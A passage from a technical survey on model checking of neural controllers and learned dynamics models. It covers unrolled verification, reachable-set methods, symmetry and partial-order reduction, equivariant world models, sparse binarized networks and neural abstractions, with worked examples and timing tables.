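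Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small network that illustrates what bounds can and cannot do. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a stored value z that starts at 0:

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

z' = max(0, z + y₁ − y₂)

The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so bounds remove the split for y₂. But they overestimate z because they treat y₁ and y₂ separately. y₁ can be as large as 1 and y₂ as small as 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. However, y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. Their difference y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ ≥ x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. Neither is ever positive, so z stays at 0.

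A single split on y₁ thus proves the claim z = 0, which these bounds could not prove with any number of steps. The claim is also an inductive invariant, so one copy of the network is enough to prove it for runs of any length.

### Five copies of a congestion controller

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses unrolling to prove properties for runs of any length. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, combines bounded model checking with k-induction and passes the queries to the neural network solver Marabou. One of its examples is Aurora, a neural controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet.

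Aurora takes 30 inputs, three measurements for each of its last ten rate changes: whether delays are growing, how long they are compared with the shortest delay seen, and how the sending rate compares with the arrival rate. The network has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units and a single output, which is positive if Aurora should send faster and negative if it should slow down.

Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. For each property, the solver looked for k consecutive states in which Aurora does not make the required change. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must make the change at least once in every k steps. Aurora should work from any state, so every state counts as initial and the proof needs no separate base case.

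The first property needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. Two copies of the network have 96 ReLU units, which allow up to 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, combinations of cases. The second needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Five copies have 240 units, which allow up to 2^240, or about 1.8 × 10^72, combinations. In both proofs the solver must have ruled out almost all of the combinations without checking each one.

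Two features of the problem made it easier to solve. Consecutive states share nine of their ten sets of measurements, because each step adds a new set and discards the oldest, so five copies of the network have only 42 distinct inputs instead of 150. Excellent conditions also fix ten of Aurora's 30 inputs exactly and confine the other twenty to narrow ranges. whiRL 2.0 uses these ranges to tighten the bounds on each unit before the search, so few units are likely to have room to switch between active and inactive.

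Poor conditions allow a much wider range of inputs, because the ratio of data sent to data received only has to be at least 2 and has no upper limit. This is probably part of why the proof took longer. Because the two properties differ in both k and the range of inputs, comparing their proof times does not isolate the effect of unrolling.

A neural dynamics model would lack much of this help. Aurora's new measurements come from the internet, and the property gives their range in advance for every step, so the copies of the network are linked mainly through shared inputs. In a dynamics model, the output of each copy is the next copy's input. The solver must calculate the range of a later state through all the earlier copies, and as with z, the bounds can become looser at each step.

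### Carrying the reachable set forward

An unrolled query for ten steps repeats much of the work of the query for nine. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, avoided this for controllers with two state variables. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear formula within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated all the regions once. They then calculated where one step takes the polygons that contain the initial states, and started the next step from the result.

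This is the symbolic search used by BDD-based checkers, with polygons in place of decision diagrams. It can also skip parts of a new set that earlier steps covered. If a step adds no new states, the search has found an inductive invariant, and the controller is safe at every future step.

The table compares the number of steps each method covered within an hour. Reluplex, the forerunner of Marabou, had to solve an unrolled formula.

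| Controller | Steps with exact regions | Steps with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, ending in a counterexample | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

On the pendulum, the search took about half an hour to find a violation that appeared only at step 51, far beyond what Reluplex could reach.

The method depends on having few dimensions. In a plane, each first-layer ReLU unit switches between its two cases along a straight line, so 48 units create at most 1,177 regions. In Aurora's 30-dimensional input space, they can create up to about 2.7 × 10^14. Deeper networks have more regions even in a plane. Sotoudeh and Thakur found between 30,000 and 39,000 regions in two-dimensional slices of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, although each slice took only 10 to 13 seconds to compute.

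### Agents with memory

Controllers with memory are closer to dynamics models. At each step, a recurrent network takes an observation and its hidden state, and outputs an action and a new hidden state. The mapping to the new hidden state is a learned transition function, because the network takes that state as input at the next step. Dreamer's world models also have a recurrent state.

Hosseini and colleagues verified such agents against temporal logic properties. Their program first propagates bounds through time. If these are too loose, it solves an exact mixed-integer linear programming problem, in which a 0-1 variable represents whether each ReLU is active. Before solving, it uses the bounds to fix as many of these variables as possible.

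In one test, an agent with two recurrent layers of 32 units each steers a lunar lander in the wind. The property to verify is that the lander's tilt stays below π/30 after a given number of steps. The table compares the new method with an older method that unrolls the recurrent network into a feedforward network, and with exact programming alone. The time limit was 10,000 seconds.

| Steps | Older unrolling (s) | Exact programming alone (s) | With bounds (s) |
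|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 13 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336 | 193 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

A better encoding helped a lot, but the time still grew eightfold between five and ten steps. Bounds alone were enough only for the queries for the first two or three steps. In another environment, where two or four agents move towards landmarks, Hosseini and colleagues found that time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

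They proved that no algorithm can decide every case when the property has no time limit. Their program therefore tries two ways to find an inductive invariant. The first collects the reachable states until a step adds nothing new, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did. The second starts from all states, reachable or not, applies the transition repeatedly, and checks whether all the remaining states are good. The second way works when the controller soon corrects any starting position, because the proof then needs only a few steps.

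They used this to check whether agents keep a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. An agent with two recurrent layers of 16 units each passed for all four limits on the pole's angle, in 5 to 12 seconds per limit. An agent with one layer of 32 units was much harder to check. The strictest limit took 41 seconds, one of the looser limits took 7,571 seconds, and the checks for the other two timed out. A proof for the strictest limit also covers the looser ones, so the differences in time between limits come from the search rather than the agent's behaviour. It would be hard to predict from a network's size whether a proof will take seconds or hours.

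These environments contain trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. The proofs therefore apply to the approximated equations.

### Whether IC3 would transfer

IC3 seems attractive for networks because each of its queries contains only one copy of the transition relation. Aurora has 48 hidden units, so a query would need to split on at most 48 ReLU units, however long the runs are. How well IC3 works would depend heavily on how many literals it could drop during generalization. This reasoning is based on how IC3 and neural networks work, and experiments could prove it wrong.

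In circuits, IC3 can often drop most of the literals. If a bit of the next state is the "and" of three signals, it must be 0 when any one of them is 0, whatever the other variables are. A binarized neuron with 64 inputs and a threshold of 32 usually requires many more literals. Its output is certain to be 1 only if at least 32 literals are known to be true, and certain to be 0 only if at least 33 are known to be false. Any list of literals that settles this neuron's output therefore covers at most one in four billion input states. A state with many such neurons would usually need even more literals.

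But a network can depend on every input in principle and still ignore many of them in practice. Amir and colleagues found an example in DeepRM, a neural controller that assigns computing jobs to machines. They let all 20 inputs describing processor and memory use take any value. Within seconds, whiRL 2.0 proved that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, the controller prefers scheduling the second job to waiting. This is a flaw, because it does so even when no resources are available. The 20 inputs are therefore irrelevant to this property.

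A learned model can also inherit short invariants from its environment. In the 5 × 5 maze, exactly one of the 25 position bits is true. Expressing this takes 300 two-literal clauses, each ruling out one pair of positions, and one 25-literal clause requiring at least one bit to be true. Starting from a state that satisfies these clauses, a network that predicts every legal move correctly reaches only states that also satisfy them, however densely its layers are connected. IC3 would still have to find the clauses.

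With real-valued states, IC3 would have to widen numerical bounds as well as drop literals. whiRL 2.0 already does this for one bound at a time. The user chooses a measurement or output, and the tool uses binary search to find the point at which a violation becomes possible. Within seconds, it found a limit on how sharply Aurora can slow down in excellent conditions. A box with d variables has 2d such bounds, and widening one may leave less room to widen the others.

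Slow queries are another obstacle. IC3 makes a very large number of queries and relies on each taking only milliseconds. A million queries would take about 17 minutes at a millisecond each, but more than eleven days at a second each. The IC3 implementation in nuXmv failed on the neural policies of Vinzent and colleagues, which is consistent with this argument, but it is unclear whether long clauses or slow queries caused the failure.

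### Tools for a single decision

Most tools for verifying neural controllers do not unroll anything. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts 17 entries by how far ahead they look, and 14 cover only one decision. These include 10 of the 11 formal methods, which give guarantees without probabilities. The other formal method verifies learned Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles into a stable state.

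A typical single-decision property is that a robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Checking such a property needs no model of the environment, which is one reason the tools for it are the most mature. But as Marzari and colleagues point out, a controller can satisfy the property at every step and still cause a collision through errors that build up over time. The survey lists Marabou under single decisions, but Amir and colleagues used it for proofs over five steps, so the survey's categories do not strictly limit what the tools can do.

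Single-pass tools could be more useful for a neural dynamics model than for a controller. The consecution check tests whether any step leads out of a set S. If the network computes the next state, this check involves only one pass through the network. Given a suitable S, a tool built for single decisions could therefore prove safety for runs of any length.

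## 2018–2026: symmetry and independence in learned dynamics

Bounded model checking and IC3 can work with any transition relation that a solver can handle, including one defined by a neural network. Partial-order reduction also needs pairs of actions that lead to the same state in either order, and symmetry reduction also needs transformations of the state that leave the transition relation unchanged. Training a network on recorded data does not guarantee that the learned dynamics will have either property.

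### Two actions in either order

The processes in a concurrent program move one at a time, so their steps can occur in many orders, many of which a model checker can skip. A neural dynamics model usually computes every new state variable from all the old ones in a single pass, so a step contains nothing to reorder.

The actions in successive steps can still be reordered. Two actions a and b commute in state s if

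f(f(s, a), b) = f(f(s, b), a).

Classical independence also requires that neither action disables the other. A network usually meets this condition because it accepts every action in every state. The commutativity equation, which requires both orders of the actions to lead to the same state, is harder to satisfy.

Suppose action a should add 1 to x and action b should add 1 to y, but the network has learned to add 1 + 0.001y to x for a. From (0, 0), a followed by b leads to (1, 1), while b followed by a leads to (1.001, 1). If every state with x above 1.0005 is bad, a checker that explores only a followed by b misses the violation.

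When a model's states are bits, as in Say and Sanner's models, the results of taking two actions in either order can be compared exactly. Mann and Barrett's independence test for circuits could therefore work on such a model, using a query with four copies of the network, two for each order. For real-valued states, a similar query could prove an upper limit on the difference between the two results.

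### When actions nearly commute

Partial order reduction can still be used when the order of two actions affects the resulting state, if there is a proved bound on the difference. Fan, Huang and Mitra (2016), in *Approximate Partial Order Reduction*, call two actions ε-independent if, from every state, taking them in either order gives the same values for the discrete variables and values at most ε apart for the real-valued variables.

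Later steps can enlarge the difference. Suppose every action has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, meaning that it never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of L. Moving one action past n others then changes the final state by at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

Each swap contributes a difference of up to ε, and every action after that swap can multiply it by L.

The algorithm groups action sequences that differ only by such swaps and follows one sequence from each group. It surrounds the resulting state with a ball large enough to contain the states reached by the other sequences in the group. Fan and colleagues proved that the balls together contain every state reachable within the time limit. If all the actions are ε-independent, a group depends only on how often each action occurs. Three actions over ten steps then give 59,049 sequences but only 66 groups.

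One example was a building with three heated rooms, whose controllers switch the heaters on or off in any order. Over eight rounds there are about 1.7 million possible orders. The algorithm needed to follow only one, which took a millisecond, while trying them all from a single starting state took 434 seconds. ε was 0.6, small enough because the permitted temperatures ranged from 60 to 79.

These examples use hand-written equations. The method could also work on a network, given proved values for ε and L, but no one appears to have published an example. *STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2023) automates partial-order reduction for systems of several agents, but those agents are written in a specification language, not trained.

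Training can also make actions commute more closely. *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* (2024) describes a model that predicts the change each action causes in the latent state and is trained to make that change depend little on the current state. If each action always added the same vector, any two actions would commute, because the order of addition does not matter. If the changes caused by actions a and b each vary by at most η between states, the states reached by the two orders differ by at most 2η. Such training could produce a small ε, although the paper's aim is simpler dynamics, not verification.

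However, independence has to depend partly on the state. Suppose an agent in a maze has a wall directly to its right but none to the right of the square above. Moving up and then right takes the agent past the wall, while moving right and then up does not, so these actions commute only away from walls. Mann and Barrett handled similar cases with guards, and Fan and colleagues suggested local versions of ε-independence as future work.

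### Permuting neurons and permuting states

Every network has many symmetries that do not help a model checker. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. The congestion controller Aurora has 48 hidden units in one layer, which can be arranged in 48!, or about 1.2 × 10^61, ways. These rearrangements leave the transition relation unchanged and do not map any state to a different one, so every orbit contains a single state and the quotient is as large as the original system.

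Symmetry reduction instead needs a transformation g of the states and actions for which

f(g·s, g·a) = g·f(s, a).

For example, g might mirror a robot and its surroundings. If the equation holds, the mirrored state's future is the mirror image of the original state's future, so the checker only has to explore one of them.

With recurrent networks, a symmetry between two networks is easy to confuse with a symmetry between runs of one network, because the state includes the values of some hidden units. Permuting those units and their weights produces a second network whose runs are permuted copies of the first's. Symmetry reduction needs a relation between runs of the same network, so the permutation would have to leave the weights unchanged, and there is no reason to expect that from ordinary training.

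An ordinary network also does not reliably learn the symmetries of its environment. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained latent dynamics models on a limited range of orientations. The ordinary network's error on the worst unseen orientations was typically 12.7 times its error on familiar ones in two dimensions, and 17.2 times in three. Adding rotated copies of the training data reduced the ratio on the task measure to between 1.06 and 1.46, but did not make the symmetry exact.

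### The cost of approximate symmetry

Small violations of a symmetry can grow during a run. Suppose f(g·s) differs from g·f(s) by at most ε in every state, leaving out the actions for simplicity, and f has Lipschitz constant L. Start one run at s₀ and another at g·s₀. Let eₖ be the distance between the second run's state after k steps and the transformed state of the first run. The distance starts at 0, and each step gives

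eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε.

The existing difference grows by a factor of at most L, and the imperfect symmetry adds at most ε. Repeating this k times gives

eₖ ≤ ε (1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = ε (L^k − 1) / (L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the bound is kε. The table shows its value for ε = 0.001.

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
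| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |
| 1.2 | 0.026 | 45.5 | 414,000 |

If the state variables lie between −1 and 1, an error of 1.16 is more than half their range, so the explored run gives very little information about the skipped one. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the run is. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. L must also be valid throughout the relevant region, and simple methods for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant often give values that are far too high.

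In *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, Wang (2026) derived a bound with the same sum, plus terms for errors in the encoder that turns observations into latent states. In 14 tests, the measured deviation had a median of 1.1% and a maximum of 4.1%. The tests had at most eight steps and an L close to 1, so errors had little opportunity to grow. Wang estimated the errors from samples and described the result as a statistical audit, not a guarantee for every reachable state.

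Another option is to repair the symmetry before the search begins. For each state s, let g be the transformation that brings it into a standard position, such as facing north. The repaired model is

F(s) = g⁻¹·f(g·s).

The symmetrized model F turns the state to face north, applies the network f, and turns the result back. F is exactly symmetric if each state has a unique transformation g that turns it to face north. If the transformations also preserve distances, F differs from f by at most ε, the bound on f's symmetry error. Adding a disturbance of up to ε to F at each step therefore gives an exactly symmetric abstraction of f, and a safety proof for this abstraction also covers f. The disturbances can accumulate over time, as in the table.

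An agent could also use F as its dynamics model instead of f. A proof about F would then apply directly to the model in use, without a disturbance. This is reasonable if the real environment is symmetric, since f only approximates that environment. However, the solver has to encode the choice of g as well as the network, and F may jump where that choice changes abruptly.

### Agents that share one network

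Several identical agents that run the same network can have an exact symmetry whatever the network's weights are. If each agent's action is u(o), where u is the network and o is the agent's own observation, swapping two agents swaps their observations and therefore their actions.

For agents to be interchangeable, the rest of the system must also treat them alike. The network must not receive an agent's number as an input. Observations of other agents must not depend on how those agents are numbered, and adding up their contributions is one way to ensure this. If agents have memories, swapping two agents must swap their memories too. The initial states and the property must also be symmetric, as in classical symmetry reduction. A dynamics model can have the same symmetry if it applies one network to every object and adds up the objects' effects.

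The number of agents limits the saving. Four agents that can each occupy any of 100 squares have 10^8 combinations of positions, which form about 4.4 million orbits, a 23-fold reduction that is close to the maximum of 4! = 24. For ten agents, the number falls from 10^20 to about 4.3 × 10^13, which is still too many to list.

No published safety proof appears to use this symmetry for agents that share a network. Hosseini and colleagues verify systems of several neural agents with memory. Those systems would be a natural place to try using the symmetry if the agents shared their weights.

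### Symmetry built into the network

A network can also have a symmetry because of its architecture. Such a network is called equivariant. Suppose a layer has one input for a robot's left side and one for its right, and computes

left' = p · left + q · right

right' = q · left + p · right

Exchanging the inputs exchanges the outputs for any p and q. Applying a ReLU to each output preserves this property. Training can change only p and q, so it cannot break the symmetry.

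*SWAP* (2026) uses this principle in a world model for robot parkour. Like Dreamer, the model has a deterministic recurrent state and a random latent state. Both have an even number of dimensions, which alternate between features for the left and right sides, and the recurrent unit is also equivariant. The benefit for a model checker would be modest because reflecting twice restores the original state, so each orbit contains at most two states and the reduction can at most halve the number of states.

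Rotations can offer more, because there are infinitely many of them. Wang's experiments on unseen orientations also included an equivariant model, which has rotation symmetry built in. Wang found that the symmetry still held to about one part in a million after training, with the deviation due to rounding. For ε = 10^−6, L = 1.1 and 50 steps, the bound from the previous calculation is only about 0.0012. The equivariant model's error was the same on all orientations to five digits, and the model had 4.5 to 7.4 times fewer parameters than the ordinary network.

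A symmetric model can still be inaccurate. In three dimensions, the equivariant model's squared error was about 43% of the error from predicting that nothing changes. The symmetry only ensured that its predictions were equally accurate in every direction. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) separately requires the predicted next latent state to equal the encoding of the real next observation, and an equivariant network can fail this accuracy test at every step.

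The environment must have the symmetry as well. On a tabletop, gravity leaves only rotations around the vertical axis. Interactions between objects reduce the symmetry further. Two objects that are far apart can each be rotated without affecting the other, but once they can collide, only rotations of the whole scene remain symmetries.

Other projects build different symmetries into world models. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) uses a recurrent memory with symmetries that depend on time, such as steady motion. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) imposes symmetry on the latent space without equivariant layers, because equivariant networks take more computation. Researchers build in these symmetries mainly to help models generalise better from less data. The symmetries are also useful for model checking, but verification researchers have hardly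 used them so far.

### Reusing reachable sets

Control researchers have used symmetry to speed up safety checks for systems with known equations. If a system is symmetric, transforming the set of starting states transforms the set of reachable states in the same way. A checker can therefore compute one reachable set and move or rotate it to get the others.

Continuous symmetries can also remove dimensions. If the symmetries have r independent parameters and the property is symmetric too, a grid in n dimensions with m cells per axis may need only m^(n−r) cells instead of m^n. Permuting a fixed number of agents does not reduce the exponent.

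Maidens and Arcak (2018), in *Exploiting symmetry for discrete-time reachability computations*, studied two vehicles, one of which tries to get the other into its camera's view. Each vehicle has two position coordinates and a heading, for a total of six dimensions. Only their relative position and heading matter, so the first vehicle can be fixed at the origin, leaving three dimensions. With five grid points per dimension, this reduced the time for one step of the computation from 176 seconds to 0.87. With 11 points, a reduced step took 10 seconds, while the full computation did not finish in two hours.

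The method only requires evaluating f and verifying its symmetry, so f need not be a short formula. An equivariant network could meet both conditions. But Maidens and Arcak's example contains no network, and their grid would still be impractical for a latent state with dozens of remaining dimensions.

In *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications*, Sibai and Mitra (2020) applied symmetry to vehicles that follow a route. Their abstraction treats straight segments of the same length as one, because driving them differs mainly in position and direction. For a robot on an S-shaped route with 16 segments, the abstraction reduced computation time from 1.3 minutes to 0.14.

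Merging segments makes the result less precise, because the merged segment must cover every way the vehicle might enter any of the originals. The starting sets were 23% larger on average when Sibai and Mitra used only shifts, and 141% larger when they also used rotations. But the abstraction can make a proof over unbounded time possible. A vehicle on an endless route may travel arbitrarily far while its position relative to the current segment stays within a fixed region. The search can then reach a fixed point that it would never reach in the original coordinates.

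### Neural controllers in SceneChecker

*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2021) added refinement to this method. It first merges all segments related by the chosen symmetries. If it cannot prove the merged system safe, it splits a merged segment in two and tries again. For a car with a conventional controller and a route of 520 segments, it took 4.5 minutes, compared with 95 minutes for the reachability tool DryVR alone.

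SceneChecker's experiments also included neural controllers. The quadrotor's controller had two hidden layers of 20 units each and chose among eight control inputs. The table gives the total time in minutes. DryVR computed the reachable sets in every case.

| Segments in the route | DryVR alone | SceneChecker, shifts only | SceneChecker, shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
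| 458 | 46 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| 520 | 55 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

Using more symmetries did not always help. On the longest route, shifts alone reduced the 520 segments to seven, which was enough for the proof. Adding rotations reduced them to one, but this abstraction was too imprecise, so SceneChecker had to split it six times and also ended with seven segments.

The neural controller already had shift symmetry, because its input was the difference between the quadrotor's state and the planned path, but it lacked rotation symmetry. Sibai and colleagues added rotation symmetry by rotating each input to a standard direction, running the network, and rotating the output back, which is the same construction as F. The results with rotations therefore apply to the modified controller, not the original network.

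SceneChecker also requires the user to supply the symmetries and does not check that they are correct. DryVR uses simulations to estimate how fast nearby runs separate, so its bounds hold only with high probability. Sibai and colleagues tried Verisig, a verifier designed for neural controllers, but it could take 30 minutes or longer on routes with fewer than five segments. They did not address symmetries that permute agents, leaving these for future work.

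### Symmetric dynamics among asymmetric obstacles

A vehicle may move the same way everywhere even if the obstacles around it aren't arranged symmetrically. Sibai, Huriot and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis*, used this to build a controller that docks a ship among obstacles. They divided the ship's position and heading into a grid and considered 729 possible control inputs. Because the ship's motion is symmetric in all three dimensions, they needed to compute only one reachable set per input. Without using this symmetry, they would have needed about 86 million sets on the finest grid, one for each input in each of the 117,340 cells without an obstacle or target.

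The algorithm also grouped cells with similar positions relative to the target and obstacles. If an input worked in one cell, the algorithm tried it early in similar cells, but still checked that it was safe there. A misleading similarity could therefore waste time but could not make the controller unsafe. The total speed-up was only 1.5 to 1.7 times, because the algorithm still had to search for a suitable input in every cell.

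Of these four applications, only SceneChecker included neural networks, which it used as controllers. Equivariant world models could provide the exact symmetry these methods need, but apparently no published safety proof uses symmetry reduction on a learned dynamics model. Such a proof would also need to represent obstacles in the latent state so that they move correctly when the checker shifts or rotates a reachable set.

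## 2020–2026: choosing models and proofs that avoid the explosion

Equivariant layers give a network an exact symmetry before any search begins. Training can add other properties that make the network easier to check, such as few connections and low thresholds. If the model has to stay as it is, a checker can sometimes analyze a simpler model in its place, use a proof that needs no state graph, or provide a weaker guarantee.

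### Sparse networks with low thresholds

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, trained binarized image classifiers to suit a SAT solver. The weights could be 0 as well as +1 or −1, so a neuron could ignore most of its inputs. They also changed the solver to count each neuron's true and false literals, instead of translating the neuron into clauses, and to fix the output as soon as the count determines it. The solver change alone made verification more than a hundred times faster.

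The position of the zeros mattered as much as their number. In one network for recognizing handwritten digits, the usual method of setting small weights to zero removed 81% of all weights but only 16% of those in the first layer. Jia and Rinard instead gave every weight its own trainable on-off switch, which removed 84% overall and 91% in the first layer. The average solving time fell from 756 to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%.

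For larger networks they also penalised high thresholds. If a neuron tests whether at most b of its literals are true, b + 1 true literals are enough to determine the output, so a small b helps the solver. The table shows the effect on a network with four convolutional layers.

| Images | Penalty | Average b | Average solving time (s) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | none | 148.3 | 2,443 | 98.88% |
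| Handwritten digits | strongest | 2.7 | 0.005 | 96.26% |
| Small photographs | none | 123.8 | 206 | 53.91% |
| Small photographs | strongest | 2.1 | 0.009 | 35.17% |

Accuracy fell slightly on digits but severely on photographs. Jia and Rinard also compared their networks with real-valued networks of the same design that other researchers had trained to be easy to verify. Jia and Rinard's networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify in total, but their accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points lower on digits and 3 to 15 points lower on photographs.

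These were classifiers, and each query covered a single pass, but the same features should also help with a transition relation. The BDD for "at least 3 of 64 literals" has 186 decision nodes, compared with 1,056 for "at least 32 of 64", because a partial count has only four values that matter instead of 33. IC3 would benefit less from low thresholds alone, because showing that a neuron with threshold 3 outputs 0 still requires 62 of its 64 literals to be false. It would also need neurons with few inputs. A loss of accuracy may do more harm in a dynamics model than in a classifier, because each prediction becomes the input to the next step.

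### One small network per region

Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024), in *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, simplified a dynamics model by splitting it into small networks, one for each part of the state space. Their method repeatedly cuts the state space in half, as long as a cut separates enough of the training data, and merges two parts if one network predicts well enough in both.

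It then divides the space again, into cells, and builds a finite abstraction for an ordinary model checker, as the grid methods do. Computing the transitions involves only small networks, but the number of cells can still explode.

### From a network to a hybrid automaton

A small network can also stand in for dynamics that are hard to verify directly. The neural abstractions of Abate and colleagues do this for known differential equations. One of their examples is a water tank whose level x obeys

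ẋ = 1.5 − √x.

The level starts between 0 and 0.01 and must not reach 2 within two units of time. The slope of √x is infinite at x = 0, so Flow*, an established tool that relies on derivatives, cannot handle the equation.

A hand-made network with two ReLU units is enough to illustrate the method:

N(x) = 1.5 − 2x + (4/3) max(0, x − 1/4) + (4/15) max(0, x − 1)

1. **Train.** Normally, gradient descent fits the network to sampled values of the equation. Here the weights are already given.
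2. **Bound the error.** A solver searches for a level between 0 and 2 at which N(x) and 1.5 − √x differ by more than ε. If ε is 0.1, it can find x = 1/16, where the difference is 0.125, and training would continue with that point added. If ε is 0.125, no such level exists.
3. **Read off the regions.** Two units have four on-off patterns, but only three can occur, because x cannot be above 1 and below 1/4. Within each region the network is linear:
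   - from 0 to 1/4, ẋ = 1.5 − 2x + d
   - from 1/4 to 1, ẋ = 7/6 − 2x/3 + d
   - from 1 to 2, ẋ = 0.9 − 0.4x + d

The disturbance d can take any value between −0.125 and 0.125. Computing the reachable states shows that the highest level these equations allow after two units of time is about 1.49. The abstraction never reaches 2, so the real tank does not either.

The real level after two units of time is at most about 1.30. The gap between 1.30 and 1.49 comes from the error bound. The proof would fail with a much larger ε.

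The three equations and the rules for switching between them form a hybrid automaton in which each region is a mode. Abate and colleagues passed their automata to SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid automata with linear equations.

In larger networks, most on-off patterns usually cannot occur. The program goes through the units one at a time and uses linear programming to fix each unit as on or off if its boundary does not cross the current region. A network for a jet engine had 26 units and about 67 million on-off patterns, but only eight modes.

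| System | Variables | Modes | Neural abstraction (s) | Flow* (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 8 | 215 | 1.3 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 29 | 219 | 62 |
| Equation with nested exponential | 2 | 12 | 308 | no proof after 1,034 |
| Water tank | 1 | 6 | 49 | cannot handle |
| First system with a root term | 2 | 12 | 19 | cannot handle |
| Second system with a root term | 2 | 32 | 59 | cannot handle |

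The method was much slower than Flow* on the first two systems, but it proved safety in four cases where Flow* could not. None of these systems has more than three variables.

### Precision and the number of regions

Training puts region boundaries where they reduce the error most, whereas a regular mesh has the same resolution everywhere. For the steam governor, Abate and colleagues calculated an error bound of 0.89 for a mesh with 192 pieces, while a network with about 27 pieces had an average bound of 0.27. The smaller number of pieces matters because tools for hybrid automata rarely handle more than about a hundred modes.

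*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* compares three kinds of network. The table below gives averages for the second system with a root term. The reachability analysis covers one unit of time, and the total also includes training and certification.

| Output within a region | Modes | Error bound | Reachability (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 73 | 1.97 | 16 | 33 |
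| Linear | 24 | 0.12 | 4 | 86 |
| Smooth curve, no separate regions | 1 | 0.08 | 266 | 368 |

The constant version was the fastest overall, but its error bound was about sixteen times that of the linear version. The smooth version was the most precise, but its reachability analysis took about sixty times as long as the linear version's. A coarse network is therefore worth trying first if the bad states are far from the expected runs.

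The paper also applies the method to a learned dynamics model, a network with three hidden layers trained on data from a system with two variables. Flow* needed 205 seconds to compute the reachable states of the original network. Building, certifying and analysing a linear abstraction with five units and an error bound of 0.2 took about 18 seconds.

### Certifying the error in seven dimensions

Proving the error bound can take most of the running time. For a water-tank system with six variables, it took 323 of 426 seconds on average, while reachability analysis took less than a second.

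*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* speeds up this step by dividing the state space into boxes. In each box, a linear function approximates the original dynamics, and a formula bounds how far the two can differ. The solver Marabou then compares the network with the linear function. If Marabou finds a violation, the program evaluates the original dynamics at that point. If the violation is spurious, the program splits the box and tries again, much as counterexample-guided refinement splits abstract states.

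Certification took 94.5 seconds for a spacecraft model with seven variables and a network with 192 hidden units. The SMT solver dReal, which Abate and colleagues had used, did not finish within an hour. For the water tank with a network of the same size, the time fell from 459 seconds to 0.56 seconds. But these times cover only the error bound, and a safety proof would still need a reachability computation. A network with 192 units may have far more regions than tools for hybrid automata can handle.

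Certification took much longer when the dynamics to be approximated were themselves a large network. In the paper's example, that network had 4.2 million parameters and was trained to imitate the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables. Certifying a 67,000-parameter replacement to an error bound of 0.6 took 89 hours and used about 3.5 million boxes.

In another test, a network predicted 50 steps of a simple system with a mean squared error of 0.002. The method still found 29 starting points where the error exceeded 0.1. It certified the predictions on 99.03% of the input region, so an operator could avoid the rest.

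### Proof by a ranking function

Hybrid automata and grids still require a list of regions, but a certificate, which is a function on states, does not. Its conditions concern one step at a time, and together they imply the property for every run. An inductive invariant is a certificate for safety. Properties such as "the buffer becomes full again and again" need a function that measures progress.

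*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trains small neural networks as ranking functions for hardware designs. One example is a buffer that fills to seven packets one at a time, empties, and repeats this forever.

A run violates the property if, after some point, the buffer is never full. A small automaton detects such runs. It starts in state q₀ and nondeterministically chooses when to move to q₁, where it can take steps only while the buffer is not full. If no run lets it stay in q₁ forever, the property holds.

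The proof uses a ranking function V, which depends on the state of the buffer and the state of the automaton. It has to meet two conditions:

- V never increases in any step.
- V decreases in every step that starts in q₁.

V has finitely many values, so it cannot decrease forever, and the automaton cannot stay in q₁ forever.

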